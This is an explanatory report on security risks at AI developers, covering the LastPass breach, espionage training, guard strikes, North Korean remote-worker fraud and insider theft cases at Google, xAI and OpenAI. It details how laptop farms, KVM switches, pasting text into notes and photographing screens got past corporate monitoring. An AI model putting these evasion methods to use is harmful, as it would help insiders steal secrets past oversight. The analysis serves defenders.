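The LastPass theft mentioned earlier happened outside the AI industry, but the company disclosed enough to trace each step. It began in August 2022, when an attacker took over a software engineer's company laptop. The attacker used it to reach the development environment and steal source code, technical documents and some encrypted credentials. The credentials were of little use without decryption keys, which only four engineers could access.

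The attacker targeted one of the four engineers at home. The engineer's personal computer was running media software with a known flaw, which the attacker used to install a keylogger, a program that records what a person types. When the engineer later used that computer to log in to the company password vault, the keylogger captured the master password. After the engineer completed the second login step, the attacker got into the vault and exported its contents, including the keys to LastPass's cloud backups.

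LastPass said this second stage lasted from 12 August to 26 October, about 75 days. For much of that time the attacker used valid credentials, so the activity was hard to tell from the engineer's own work. An automated warning about unusual behaviour in the cloud account eventually revealed the attack. By then the attacker had copied backups of customers' vaults, in which website addresses were readable and passwords were encrypted.

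The managed-device rule described earlier would have stopped the attack most directly, because the vault would not have opened on the home machine and the keylogger would have had no company password to record. Updating the media software would also have worked, but an employer can't reliably update computers it doesn't control. The second login step didn't stop the attacker, who let the engineer complete it.

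Two further controls could have stopped the attacker later. If the storage had accepted requests only from LastPass's own servers, the stolen keys would not have worked on the attacker's machines. Requiring two people to approve any export of those keys would have forced the attacker to deceive or compromise a second engineer. Requiring staff to work in the office would probably have made no difference, because an engineer who is there even five days a week can still open the vault at home in the evening.

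Managed devices do not fully solve the problem either, since the first stage started on a company laptop. The case also complicates the earlier argument for authorising few people, which assumed that each person's compromise was a matter of chance, because this attacker chose the target. When only four people hold the keys, an attacker who learns their names knows whose homes to study. Small groups are still safer, but a developer has to protect each member, including the equipment they use outside work, much better.

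The nearest equivalent at an AI developer would be an administrator who can unlock the storage that holds model weights, although a limit on outbound data would still slow a theft of the weights.

### Strangers, logos and cafés

Developers rely largely on training to manage the human risks of working outside the office. An October 2026 *Wall Street Journal* investigation, carried by Mint, describes OpenAI's training based on accounts from people familiar with the sessions. The company tells employees not to wear its logo outside the office and to use screen filters on public transport. It also warns them that outsiders may offer money, listen in cafés or try to seduce them. Employees often get reminders on Slack. Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings.

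In one OpenAI scenario, a spy who regularly brings a child to a San Francisco playground befriends an employee who is there with their own child, and works questions about the employee's job into the small talk. The story shows how elicitation works, because the setting gives both adults an innocent reason to meet repeatedly and no single question needs to sound odd. It is less useful as evidence of how often this happens. Mint presents it as a training scenario, whereas World Journal's *頂尖AI公司防間諜 要求員工別做「這些事」*, a Chinese-language article that draws on the *New York Post*, retells it as something that happened to an employee.

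In another story from the training, a foreign intelligence service sent a blonde woman with champagne to an American diplomat's hotel room in Russia. After he refused, it sent a red-haired woman, and then a young man. The lesson for researchers is that a professional adversary will try again with a different approach, so they still need to be careful after turning down one stranger.

According to World Journal, Anthropic has banned nearly all merchandise with its logo and reminds staff to hide their badges when they leave the building. These precautions are easy and sensible. A logo on a jacket shows an eavesdropper in a café which customers work on AI, and it also identifies employees to people who may want to hurt them. Hindustan Times' *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* reports that San Francisco police have responded to several threats against staff at Anthropic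 and OpenAI.

Hiding a company logo does less against an adversary who already knows a researcher's name. Researchers publish papers, speak at conferences and list their employers online, so a foreign intelligence service could choose a target from public information and then find out which playground the family uses. At that point, the defence is the researcher's own judgement about what to say. RAND includes awareness training at ISL2 and a duty to report certain relationships at ISL4. Those reports would give the security team a chance to notice that the same stranger has made friendly contact with several employees, but they also burden employees' private lives.

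There is little evidence on how well any of this works. An anonymous father of an Anthropic employee told the *New York Post* that his son and colleagues hardly discuss their work after hours, which is encouraging but is only one parent's impression. The companies could test the training much as they test whether staff fall for fake emails, by paying someone to strike up conversations near the office and record what staff give away. They have not published results from any such test.

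OpenAI tells staff to wipe office whiteboards after use in case an adversary has recruited someone on the kitchen or cleaning staff. These workers can enter meeting rooms when no researcher is present. Employees may also be a threat. In October, federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI employee with trying to record conversations through a device hidden in a conference room.

### When the office is less secure than home

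On 24 and 25 August 2026, Anthropic told employees at its San Francisco offices to work from home because its security contractor, Allied Universal, had warned that guards might walk out. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Tells Staff to Work From Home* that the guards' union, the Service Employees International Union, said it had neither authorised nor threatened a strike for that week.

In the dispute behind the warning, about 14,000 guards in California authorised a strike in early September, according to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026). They included guards at the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, who work for staffing agencies, not the developers. KQED's *Bay Area Security Workers Guarding Big Tech Offices Strike* (2026) reports that thousands walked out on 18 September. On the eve of the strike, no major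 technology company had announced that it would close its offices.

Anthropic did not publicly explain the August order. The most likely motive is staff safety, because the company had faced several threats that year. TechRadar's *Anthropic staff told to work from home* also assumed this. On 15 April a man got past the badge reader and into the company's lobby by walking closely behind an employee who had swiped a badge. A guard stopped him, and the man said that someone was going to kill a senior executive and that he had come to give a warning.

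TechRadar called the order to work from home a smart precaution that would have removed almost all the impact of a strike by the guards. That is fair as far as people's safety goes, but an empty building still contains whiteboards, documents, network sockets and any laptops left behind. If the guards had walked out, the researchers would have been safer at home, but fewer people would have been in the building to notice a break-in.

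Campuses can also have too few guards when nobody is on strike. World Journal's *新合約若仍談不攏 灣區科技巨頭保全1.4萬人18日開始罷工* quotes Tejinder Singh, who works nights at Google's Mountain View campus. Singh said that some night shifts had one or two guards for 10 to 15 buildings, and that someone once broke in during a shift change and stole laptops. Singh was on the union's bargaining committee and so had a reason to stress understaffing, but the account is specific enough for Google to contradict if it is wrong.

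The same article cites research from the University of California, Berkeley, which put annual turnover among California's security guards at 91.6% in 2024 and their median pay at $20.09 an hour. These figures cover the whole industry, and guards at AI companies may earn more and stay longer. But if turnover at AI companies is close to that high, developers rely on guards who are mostly new each year and are hired by another company. An adversary might find it easier to place or bribe a guard than a researcher. The guard would not have access to the cluster, but could let someone in at night to plant a microphone or tamper with a computer.

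The August order also shows that remote access has some security value. Anthropic could clear its offices at short notice because much of its staff's work can continue elsewhere. A developer that banned remote work on protected insights, as at ISL5, would have had to either bring researchers into a building without its usual guards or stop that work for two days.

### Whether remote staff cause more insider incidents

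The most useful evidence would be a comparison of insider incidents between remote and on-site staff who do similar work. No good study of this kind seems to exist for AI developers or for technology companies in general.

*Fixing Insider Threats in the AI Supply Chain*, a 2023 forum post, advises AI developers to reduce remote work where they can, arguing that people with less direct contact with an organisation's culture are more likely to act against its interests. That is plausible, but the post cites no comparison of remote and office staff. It notes that employers rarely report insider cases, because they fear for their reputations and most jurisdictions don't require them to, so any collection of known cases is probably unrepresentative.

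Surveys by security vendors are poor evidence of whether remote work has increased the risk. They commonly ask managers whether they believe it has, and the companies that pay for the surveys sell security products. Consultants' claims call for the same caution. Randy Watt, whose firm carries out security assessments, told the *Wall Street Journal* that catching one person "means there are half a dozen out there". Watt may be right that most insiders go undetected, but nothing in the article supports that number.

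Even an honestly reported count of incidents could mislead. Copying files remotely leaves a record on company systems, but describing a technique over lunch at the office doesn't, so the count would make remote staff look worse than they are. Colleagues who share a room can more easily notice that someone is in debt, angry or working strange hours, which biases the count in the other direction. And if a company lets only its most trusted people work remotely, or keeps its most sensitive projects in the office, any difference between the groups may have nothing to do with where they work.

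Serious incidents are also too rare for one company to study. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 1,000 office employees and 2 in 1,000 remote employees cause a serious incident each year. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs roughly 7.84 × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₁ − r₂)² years of employment in each group, where r₁ and r₂ are the yearly rates. In this example, that is about 23,500 years. A developer with 5,000 staff, half of them remote, would need more than nine years of data to detect even a doubling of the risk.

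Careless behaviour is common enough to study much sooner. A company about to change its attendance rules could introduce the change in some randomly chosen teams first, then compare how often staff in each group lose devices or fall for simulated phishing emails. If 10% of one group and 15% of the other failed a phishing test, about 700 people in each would be enough to detect the difference. *Fixing Insider Threats in the AI Supply Chain* notes that employee error causes more insider incidents than malice does, so the results would cover the more common part of the problem but reveal very little about employees who intend to steal.

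## Hiring remote staff who hide who they are

The controls described so far protect a developer only if it knows whom it has hired. A company that recruits entirely online may interview someone by video, post them a laptop and pay them for a year without anyone meeting them in person. North Korea's government exploits this on a large scale by placing programmers in remote jobs at foreign companies under other people's names. It takes most of their pay, which helps fund its weapons programmes.

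### From borrowed name to company payroll

The worker first needs an identity that an employer will accept, and many use stolen ones. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, sold stolen identities to workers who got jobs at 40 American companies, and a US judge sentenced him to 60 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme That Generated Income*. Others now buy identities from Americans with genuine backgrounds, Amazon's chief security officer, Steve Schmidt, told Kell (2025) in *How Amazon’s CSO defends against efforts by North Korean IT workers*. Workers also fill out their CVs with employers that exist only on paper, sometimes with a real person ready to confirm that the applicant worked there.

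The worker then has to get through the interviews. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) describes teams that pay freelancers to send as many applications as possible and to appear on camera in the worker's place. The teams also rent professional networking accounts with years of genuine activity. AI tools make the paperwork easier, and OpenAI (2025) banned ChatGPT accounts that people had used to prepare what looked like fraudulent applications for remote jobs.

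After the offer, the company posts a laptop to what it believes is the new employee's home. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* describes one case. Between July 2022 and August 2023, companies sent laptops for an employee called "Andrew M." to the Nashville homes of Matthew Knoot. Knoot logged in and installed remote desktop software, which let a North Korean in China operate the machines while appearing to the employers to be working in Nashville. The real Andrew M. was an American whose identity the group had stolen, and most of the wages were reported to the tax authorities in his name.

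A home that hosts several such machines is called a laptop farm. Some hosts use a KVM switch, a device that plugs into the laptop and lets a distant person see its screen and control its keyboard and mouse. It needs no extra software on the laptop, so a list of approved programs won't block it. A laptop farm also defeats several checks on the route to the training cluster, because the laptop belongs to the company and connects from the expected address. The host could even touch the hardware key. Anthropic requires holders of privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour, which would at least force a host to stay nearby all day.

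Some workers do the job themselves, and others pass it to freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India or Nigeria for a fraction of the salary. The FBI estimates that the North Korean government receives 85–90% of the revenue. Hosts may get very little. In one Georgia case, salaries totaled about $1.28 million, and two hosts earned at least $3,450 and $4,500, according to the Justice Department.

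The workers almost always take data too, because most of them must record their screens to show their own managers what they did that day. They record on their own computers, which may be several connections away from the company's laptop, so monitoring software on that laptop can't detect the recording. At an AI developer, this could do more damage than the lost wages, because an impostor on a research team would send algorithmic insights abroad every working day, even without orders to spy.

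### Companies reached and money earned

US prosecutors have brought enough cases to show the size of individual schemes.

| Case | Companies affected | Money earned | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman, Arizona | More than 300 | $17 million | More than eight years in prison |
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, New Jersey | More than 100 | More than $5 million | 108 and 92 months in prison |
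| Erick Prince, New York | More than 64 | More than $943,000 | 18 months in prison |
| Matthew Knoot, Nashville | At least 4 | More than $250,000 | 18 months in prison |
| Ohio indictment of October 2026 | More than 70 | More than $3 million | Charges pending |

Fortune (2025) reported that Chapman's case was one of the largest the Justice Department had charged. Chapman kept the laptops on shelves labelled by company and stolen identity, according to Korea Daily's *Stolen IDs and laptop farms*. Knoot and Prince were the seventh and eighth laptop hosts sentenced in five months.

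The five cases add up to about $26 million over several years. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* puts North Korea's earnings from such schemes at nearly $800 million in 2024 alone. Treasury didn't explain how it arrived at that figure, which probably includes work for companies outside the United States. Even so, the gap suggests that prosecutors have reached only a small part of these schemes.

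The three largest schemes earned between about $43,000 and $57,000 per company, and Prince's earned about $15,000. These amounts are less than an American software engineer usually makes in a year, so many of the jobs were probably short or part-time. Knoot's victims also spent over $500,000 checking and repairing their systems, twice what they had paid in salaries. Treasury can fine a company even if it breaks sanctions unknowingly.

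The hosts are becoming harder to find. In October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced charges against 14 people, two arrests and the seizure of about 187 devices, after operations at more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas. That is fewer than five devices per site. Two years earlier, investigators in the Wang case searched eight locations and found more than 70, or about nine per site. The comparison is rough, but it fits the FBI's observation that the workers now spread their laptops across more homes to limit what they lose in any one raid. CrowdStrike executive Adam Meyers told Volz, in *FBI disrupts Pyongyang revenue stream*, that the security company found an average of two new laptop-farm cases a day in September 2026.

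Estimates of how many large companies have hired a North Korean vary widely. In Axios' *How North Korea's IT army is hacking the global job market* (2025), nine security officials said they had yet to meet a Fortune 500 company that hadn't hired one. Charles Carmakal of Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, put the number in the hundreds, according to CyberScoop's *North Korean operatives have infiltrated hundreds of Fortune 500 companies* (2025). In the same article, the insider-risk company DTEX put the figure at 7% of its customers, although it counted only full-time employees with privileged access. Mandiant and DTEX both sell protection against the threat, but DTEX's figure is the better evidence because it is a count within a defined group, whereas companies that call in Mandiant often already suspect a problem.

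### Attempts and hires at AI developers

Amazon, which trains its own AI models, has published the most about these applicants. Schmidt said in December 2025 that his team had blocked more than 1,800 North Korean attempts to get IT jobs there, and that such applications had risen 27% from one quarter to the next. He also said the applicants increasingly want jobs in generative AI and machine learning, which pay well and give access to valuable data. The figures cover the whole company, and Amazon did not say how many attempts involved its AI research teams.

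Amazon discovered an impostor working as a systems development contractor after its security team noticed a lag in the contractor's keystrokes, ITPro reported. Such a lag can occur when someone controls a laptop in the United States from far away. Nothing in the report suggests that the contractor gained access to model weights.

In April 2025, Iain Mulholland, one of Google's security directors, said that Google had detected North Koreans among its applicants but had hired none. He also said that any company that doesn't see the problem is failing to detect it, so his first statement is best read as meaning that Google had found no such hires. There appears to be no public report of such a hire at OpenAI or Anthropic, but this is only mildly reassuring because companies seldom disclose insider cases.

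The clearest case at an AI company involves an unnamed start-up in San Francisco. Its chief operating officer told Korea Daily that several people had posed as the same applicant in interviews, and that the company didn't notice because four employees had conducted them. The day after the new hire started, an alert linked his internet address to a laptop farm in New Mexico, and the company dismissed him that day. A man in Texas then called to ask why he had received a welcome package. The case shows how an AI company can be fooled, but the start-up may not train frontier models, so it isn't evidence that a leading developer has lost secrets this way.

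A Californian defence contractor that makes AI-powered equipment suffered a more serious loss. According to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, someone overseas used the company's laptop to open technical files, including some under US arms export controls, between 19 January and 2 April 2024.

So far, though, the main motive has been money. In October 2026 Treasury sanctioned a North Korean team leader in Russia whose job included making sure workers met their financial targets, according to CBS News' *Treasury sanctions 10 North Koreans and Russians over IT worker fraud scheme*. The workers' access could still become useful to spies. John Hultquist, an analyst at Google, told CyberScoop that some of them had used the same internet addresses as North Korea's military intelligence service and could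 easily hand over their access.

North Koreans also pose as AI employers. According to ABC 17 News, they built a fake recruitment site to get applicants to run harmful code as part of a supposed test. The jobs it advertised included a product manager role for Anthropic's Claude. A researcher who took such a test on a work laptop could expose their current employer to the harmful code.

### Candidates who use their real names

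A foreign state that wants a developer's secrets can recruit a capable researcher who already has the right degree and publications, either before the researcher applies (a placed candidate) or years after the developer hires them (a recruited employee). Identity checks find nothing in either case because the researcher is using their real identity. The passport is genuine, the face matches it, and former supervisors give honest references.

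An impostor with a salary target benefits from holding several jobs at once and can lose any one of them without much harm, while a placed candidate needs only one job and has a strong reason to do it well. Schmidt noticed that fake workers write markedly worse code in the office than they do remotely, presumably because they lose outside help, but a placed candidate's code would not get worse in the office.

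The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for all attackers, from amateurs to the strongest states. More thorough background checks may uncover hidden payments, foreign obligations or a relative whom a government could threaten. But vetting to government standards is part of RAND's two highest security levels, and private employers have no access to intelligence files.

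*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) includes vetting designed for people with access to sensitive AI capabilities among the areas where developers and governments should work together. The experts did not rank it among their ten most important priorities. This is surprising, since none of the technical measures in the top ten would reveal a recruited researcher who uses their access exactly as the rules allow.

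### Checks before access, and what they cost

The FBI says no single sign reliably identifies a North Korean worker and recommends combining many weak ones, which it calls "identity in depth". Suppose 100 of 10,000 applicants are impostors, and a warning sign appears in 90% of impostors and 5% of honest applicants. A developer that rejected everyone with the sign would reject 90 impostors and 495 honest people, so most of its rejections would be mistakes. If it rejected only those who also showed a second, unrelated sign with the same accuracy, it would reject 81 impostors and about 25 honest people, but it would miss 19 impostors instead of 10.

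Genuine applicants often show the same signs as impostors. Amazon looks for a plus sign in front of a phone number, which few Americans write, but a genuine researcher who grew up abroad may write one and also have a degree from a university the recruiter doesn't know. Rejecting foreign applicants wouldn't keep impostors out, since they usually apply as Americans.

**Document and biometric checks** take the least effort. A developer can require a passport and compare it with the applicant's face on a live call, which takes minutes. This should catch a worker who has only a stolen number and a forged licence. It fails when the identity's real owner has sold it and takes the call for the worker. The FBI (2025) also suggested asking candidates to wave a hand in front of their face, which may disrupt AI-generated video. Better video models will probably make that test useless, if they haven't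 already.

**Meeting the candidate in person** is harder to get around, but not impossible. Schmidt said Amazon now holds more interviews in person and that its full return to the office makes it very hard to use someone else's identity. The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), issued with partner governments in July, describes stand-ins who meet employers in person. In 2025 the FBI had recommended in-person drug tests or fingerprinting, but 15 months later it reported that workers were paying Americans to complete both.

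A meeting therefore proves little unless the company photographs the candidate and checks that the same person turns up later. Attendance rules help against stand-ins, though they do little against a compromised laptop. If a developer expects researchers in the office a quarter of the time, a stand-in would have to discuss the work with colleagues week after week. The travel costs little compared with a researcher's pay. Delay is the bigger problem, because a candidate with a rival offer may not wait a week for a flight and a free interview room.

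**Handing over the laptop in person** prevents a company from mailing it straight to a laptop farm. This costs almost nothing extra if the new employee is coming to the office anyway, but otherwise they can't start work until they travel. The FBI's cheaper alternative is to send equipment only to the address on the employee's identity document. Neither method controls where the laptop goes afterwards, and a paid stand-in can take it to someone who runs a laptop farm.

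**Signals from the device** can reveal that later move. The start-up caught its impostor through an internet address, and Amazon caught one through slow keystrokes. A sudden change of location, unapproved remote desktop software or an attached KVM switch would also justify a closer look. Location is a weak signal when the host keeps two laptops in an ordinary home and has no history of fraud. These checks don't slow hiring, but they need staff to investigate alerts, and AI researchers who legitimately control distant machines all day will set off many false ones.

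**Background screening** checks the history of a name, so if the name belongs to a real American with a clean record, the report comes back clean no matter who is using it. Calling past employers directly helps, but the company has to find the phone number itself rather than rely on the applicant for it. Robin Kim, who runs a photo-editing start-up, told Korea Daily that a supposed former manager of one applicant spoke with the same accent as the applicant. Screening can take days or weeks, and the FBI advises companies to give no access to any system until it is complete, so a developer that hurries to bring in new staff will have them sitting idle until then.

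**Delayed access** gives the other checks time to work. A new researcher might spend the first month on published models and public data before seeing current training methods. If a developer hires 500 researchers a year and each is half as productive during a 30-day wait, it loses about 20 person-years of work annually (500 × 30/365 × 0.5). With a 90-day wait, it would lose about 62. A month would have been enough for the San Francisco start-up, which found its impostor in a day, but Knoot's laptop farm ran for about a year. Delay also wouldn't stop a placed candidate who was willing to wait for access.

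All of these checks can fail if someone else does the hiring. Amazon's impostor was a contractor, and Prince used his own company to supply "certified" workers he knew were abroad. A developer therefore needs its suppliers to apply the same checks, which removes some of the speed that makes contractors attractive. An outsider can also get in without an interview by persuading the help desk to reset an employee's login. On 30 November 2026 the FBI began a campaign urging companies to verify identity before restoring access as well as before issuing a new account, according to 조's report for Voice of America's Korean service, *새 직원, 알고 보니 해커"...FBI, 북한 등 '위장 취업' 경보*.

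## Insider cases at AI developers, and where the insiders were

In the best-known insider cases at AI developers, the insiders all applied under their real names and had a legitimate reason to be on the company's systems or in its buildings.

The facts are better established in some cases than in others. A jury has convicted one person, Linwei Ding of Google. US prosecutors have charged an OpenAI engineer and three chip engineers, two of whom used to work at Google, but they have not yet stood trial. The claims about Xuechen Li, a former xAI researcher, come from a lawsuit by the company.

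### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. The job gave him access to internal documents on Google's AI chips and the program that distributes work across thousands of those chips. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023.

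He copied text from Google's documents into Apple Notes on his company laptop, then turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those. Using Notes helped him because Google's monitoring software looked for details such as a document's author and original folder. A Google security employee testified that copying and pasting removed those details, according to The Wire China's account of the trial. The software also recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day. If it had wrongly flagged one in 10,000, staff would have had 600 false alarms to check every day.

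The indictment cited more than 500 files, but by the trial prosecutors put the total at over 1,200 documents with more than 14,000 pages. Ding uploaded nearly 600 of them in three batches between May and July 2022, while he was living in California. It is not clear whether he did so from his desk at work or from home, and his method would have worked in either place.

In June 2022 a Beijing start-up called Rongshu offered Ding the job of chief technology officer. While employed by Google, he spent almost five months in China from late October and met investors for Rongshu. He then founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build software for running large groups of AI chips, and presented it to investors in Beijing in November 2023.

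During that later trip, Ding's badge kept registering at his Google office in California. The indictment, as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*, dates three of the scans to 4, 6 and 8 December. Ding had given the badge to his intern and asked her to scan it from time to time. She testified that he had not told her he was raising money for a start-up. She also said it was not unusual for colleagues to scan each other's badges after Google introduced a return-to-office policy in 2023. The policy had given staff a reason to falsify the record of who was in the building.

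Google's systems were supposed to alert the security team if someone's badge registered in one place while their account logged in from another. The company also told staff to report remote work abroad and automatically limited network access for employees travelling to China. The internet address of Ding's laptop should have shown where he was, but Google did not flag the mismatch. A camera at the entrance had filmed the intern using Ding's badge, but investigators did not watch the footage until about 29 December.

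Google had missed a better chance three weeks earlier. On 2 December Ding uploaded another 66 files, and this time Google noticed. Some of the files contained information about employees, so the security team suspected that he was planning to leave and recruit colleagues. An investigator, Bradley Fuller, video-called him on 8 December at 9 a.m. in California, which was 1 a.m. in China. Fuller testified that the room was very dark and that Ding did not appear to be in the office. If Google had compared the call with that week's badge record, it would have had an obvious reason to ask where he was.

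Ding told Fuller that he had no other job and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Fuller closed the case. Google's logs already contained the uploads from 2022 and 2023, but nobody found them until later in the month. In the meantime, Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* (2026) dates the download to less than two weeks before he resigned. He gave notice on 26 December, so he must have downloaded them after signing the statement.

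Some 19 months after Ding's first upload, an outsider told Google about the Beijing presentation, and Google suspended his network access within about an hour. The next morning he got onto the campus with a guest badge and deleted thousands of files from his laptop before Google locked it remotely. The logs recorded the deletions, but a company that wants to preserve evidence has to lock the laptop at the same time as the account.

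In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the usual sentencing range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too lenient.

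The proven crime is therefore theft from Google, although some news reports still describe it as theft for China. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the files to anyone. A defence expert witness thought it very implausible that someone could rebuild Google's system from them. The files could still have saved a competitor some work, since a design document can show which approaches succeeded even if it isn't a complete blueprint.

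### Xuechen Li at xAI

Li was one of xAI's first 20 or so engineers. He joined in February 2024 and helped develop and train Grok, the company's main model. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) states that he had access to components across all of its technology, far broader access than Ding had at Google.

The company alleges that on 25 July 2025 Li copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage. On the same day he received the last of about $7 million from selling xAI shares. He resigned three days later, having accepted a job at OpenAI. On his last day, 1 August, he signed a certificate saying he had returned all company material. xAI noticed the transfer on 11 August, 17 days after it happened, during a routine review of logs from software meant to detect and prevent this kind of copying.

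According to xAI, Li renamed and compressed the files before uploading them, and deleted his browser history and system logs. The company says he admitted this in a handwritten statement and in two meetings, with his lawyer present. He later agreed to let investigators search his accounts, but the password for the most important one was missing. He had changed it on the day xAI first wrote to him, and his lawyer said he couldn't remember the new one.

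Li's lawyer accepted that the judge would issue a temporary restraining order but objected that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself, as Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports. That objection is a normal precaution for someone under criminal investigation and is not an admission. There appears to be no public report of a final ruling in the suit, so xAI's account remains an allegation.

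xAI also sued OpenAI, and it lost that case. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets, or that he disclosed any in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*. She dismissed the case permanently. OpenAI says that Li never worked there and that it never obtained xAI's secrets, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Suffers Second Court Blow In A Month* reports.

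The complaint lists xAI's safeguards, which included background checks, security training and encrypted laptops. None of these would stop an employee from uploading files he was allowed to open. Reviewing the logs sooner could have limited the damage. Li remained an employee for a week after the alleged copying, and his resignation gave xAI a clear reason to check his recent transfers. The complaint does not state whether he was in the office, at home or somewhere else when he allegedly copied the files.

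### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Alfozan, a Saudi citizen and permanent US resident, joined OpenAI in July 2025 and worked on its product team, according to The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026). On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recorder plugged into a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper to disguise it. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan put it there about two days earlier.

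He had no permission to enter that room or attend meetings there, according to the criminal complaint as summarised in National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*. Security cameras had filmed him near it several times, and on 5 October they allegedly filmed him going in and checking behind the television. Later that day, staff found a second, similar device in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building.

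The recorder was a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone and a memory card slot, and the television could power it indefinitely. At 64 kilobits a second, which is ample for speech, a 32-gigabyte card would hold about 46 days of sound. A recorder that saves to a card sends nothing over the company network, so the monitoring that protects a training cluster can't detect it. Unless the device can also transmit, whoever planted it has to come back for the card and could be caught on camera each time.

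Prosecutors also allege that Alfozan looked up meeting rooms and executives' whereabouts with an AI tool meant for OpenAI staff. NDTV reports that he asked which executives were visiting Saudi Arabia and which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. He used the tool for about a month, until 16 September, according to The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?*. Without it, he might have had to ask colleagues, who could have wondered why a product engineer wanted to know. Investigators linked him to a second chatbot account, associated with his wife, that someone had used to ask how to build and hide recording equipment.

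The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. He is charged with one count of intercepting or trying to intercept spoken conversations, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. His lawyer, William Pernik, called the allegations "wholly out of character" and pointed out that prosecutors had not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. Pernik also regretted that Alfozan's birthplace had attracted so much attention.

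At first, prosecutors argued that the OpenAI employee was a danger to national security. They told the court that a member of the Saudi royal family had tried to recruit him for an AI venture and that he had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. His lawyers replied that he was about to start parental leave and had a US citizenship interview on 6 November (Metz and Mekelburg, *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*; The Standard, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*). The lawyers also said the electronic devices in his home monitored heating, water and the cat's litter box.

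By late November, prosecutors said they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse then ordered his release on a $1 million bond, with a GPS ankle monitor and a curfew. Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reports that prosecutors also said at the same hearing that they had recovered 540 recordings from one of his devices, dozens of them allegedly of meetings at OpenAI. They had also found trade-secret material on his computer, though an employee may hold such material legitimately.

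If dozens of the recordings do come from OpenAI meetings, someone was probably recording for longer than the two days before staff found the device, unless the device split each meeting into many short files. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, but his lawyers plan to ask for a delay. OpenAI says it has found no sign that he gained improper access to customers' data, its source code or the weights of its models.

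This alleged method depends on being in the office. An employee at home could secretly record a video call they had joined, but could not hide a microphone in a room where other people were meeting. Physical security failed, because someone without permission could enter an executive conference room and reach the back of its television.

### Chip engineers accused of photographing screens

In February 2026 prosecutors announced charges against two sisters, Samaneh and Soroor Ghandali, who had both worked at Google, and Samaneh's husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi, an engineer at another company. The alleged secrets concern mobile processors, including their security and cryptography, so the case involves an AI developer but not AI research.

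According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, Samaneh Ghandali sent hundreds of Google files to channels on an outside messaging platform. Google's security systems detected her activity, and the company cut off her access in August 2023. She then signed a statement that she had not shared confidential information with anyone outside Google.

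After that, she and Khosravi allegedly changed their method and, over several months, photographed hundreds of computer screens showing confidential material from Google and from Khosravi's employer. The night before the couple flew to Iran in December 2023, she allegedly took about 24 pictures of his work computer with her phone. She did not work for his company, so she presumably took them at home or somewhere else outside its offices. If the allegations are true, this case best shows, among those covered here, how working away from the office can help an insider, because few people could let a spouse photograph their work computer in a staffed office without attracting attention.

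The charges also suggest that blocking one route may push a determined person to one that is harder to detect. Google's software could detect a transfer to a messaging platform but not a phone pointed at a screen.

Mint reports that Apple and OpenAI have been in litigation over claims that poached employees took confidential files to their new employers.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Status | Where the person was | Asset | Method | Means of detection |
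|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Convicted of trade secret theft | Based at a California office, with long stays in China | Designs of AI chips and data-centre software | Pasted text into notes and uploaded them as PDFs | Outside tip, three weeks after Google closed an internal inquiry |
| Li, xAI | Alleged in a civil suit | Lived in California; location during the copying not public | Confidential files related to Grok | Uploaded renamed and compressed files from a work laptop | Review of logs after 17 days |
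| Alfozan, OpenAI | Charged; pleaded not guilty | San Francisco office | Executives' conversations | Hidden recorder | Staff found the device |
| Ghandali sisters and Khosravi, Google and others | Charged | Silicon Valley companies; some photographs probably taken outside the office | Processor designs and security | Messaging channels, then photographs of screens | Google's monitoring caught the file transfers |

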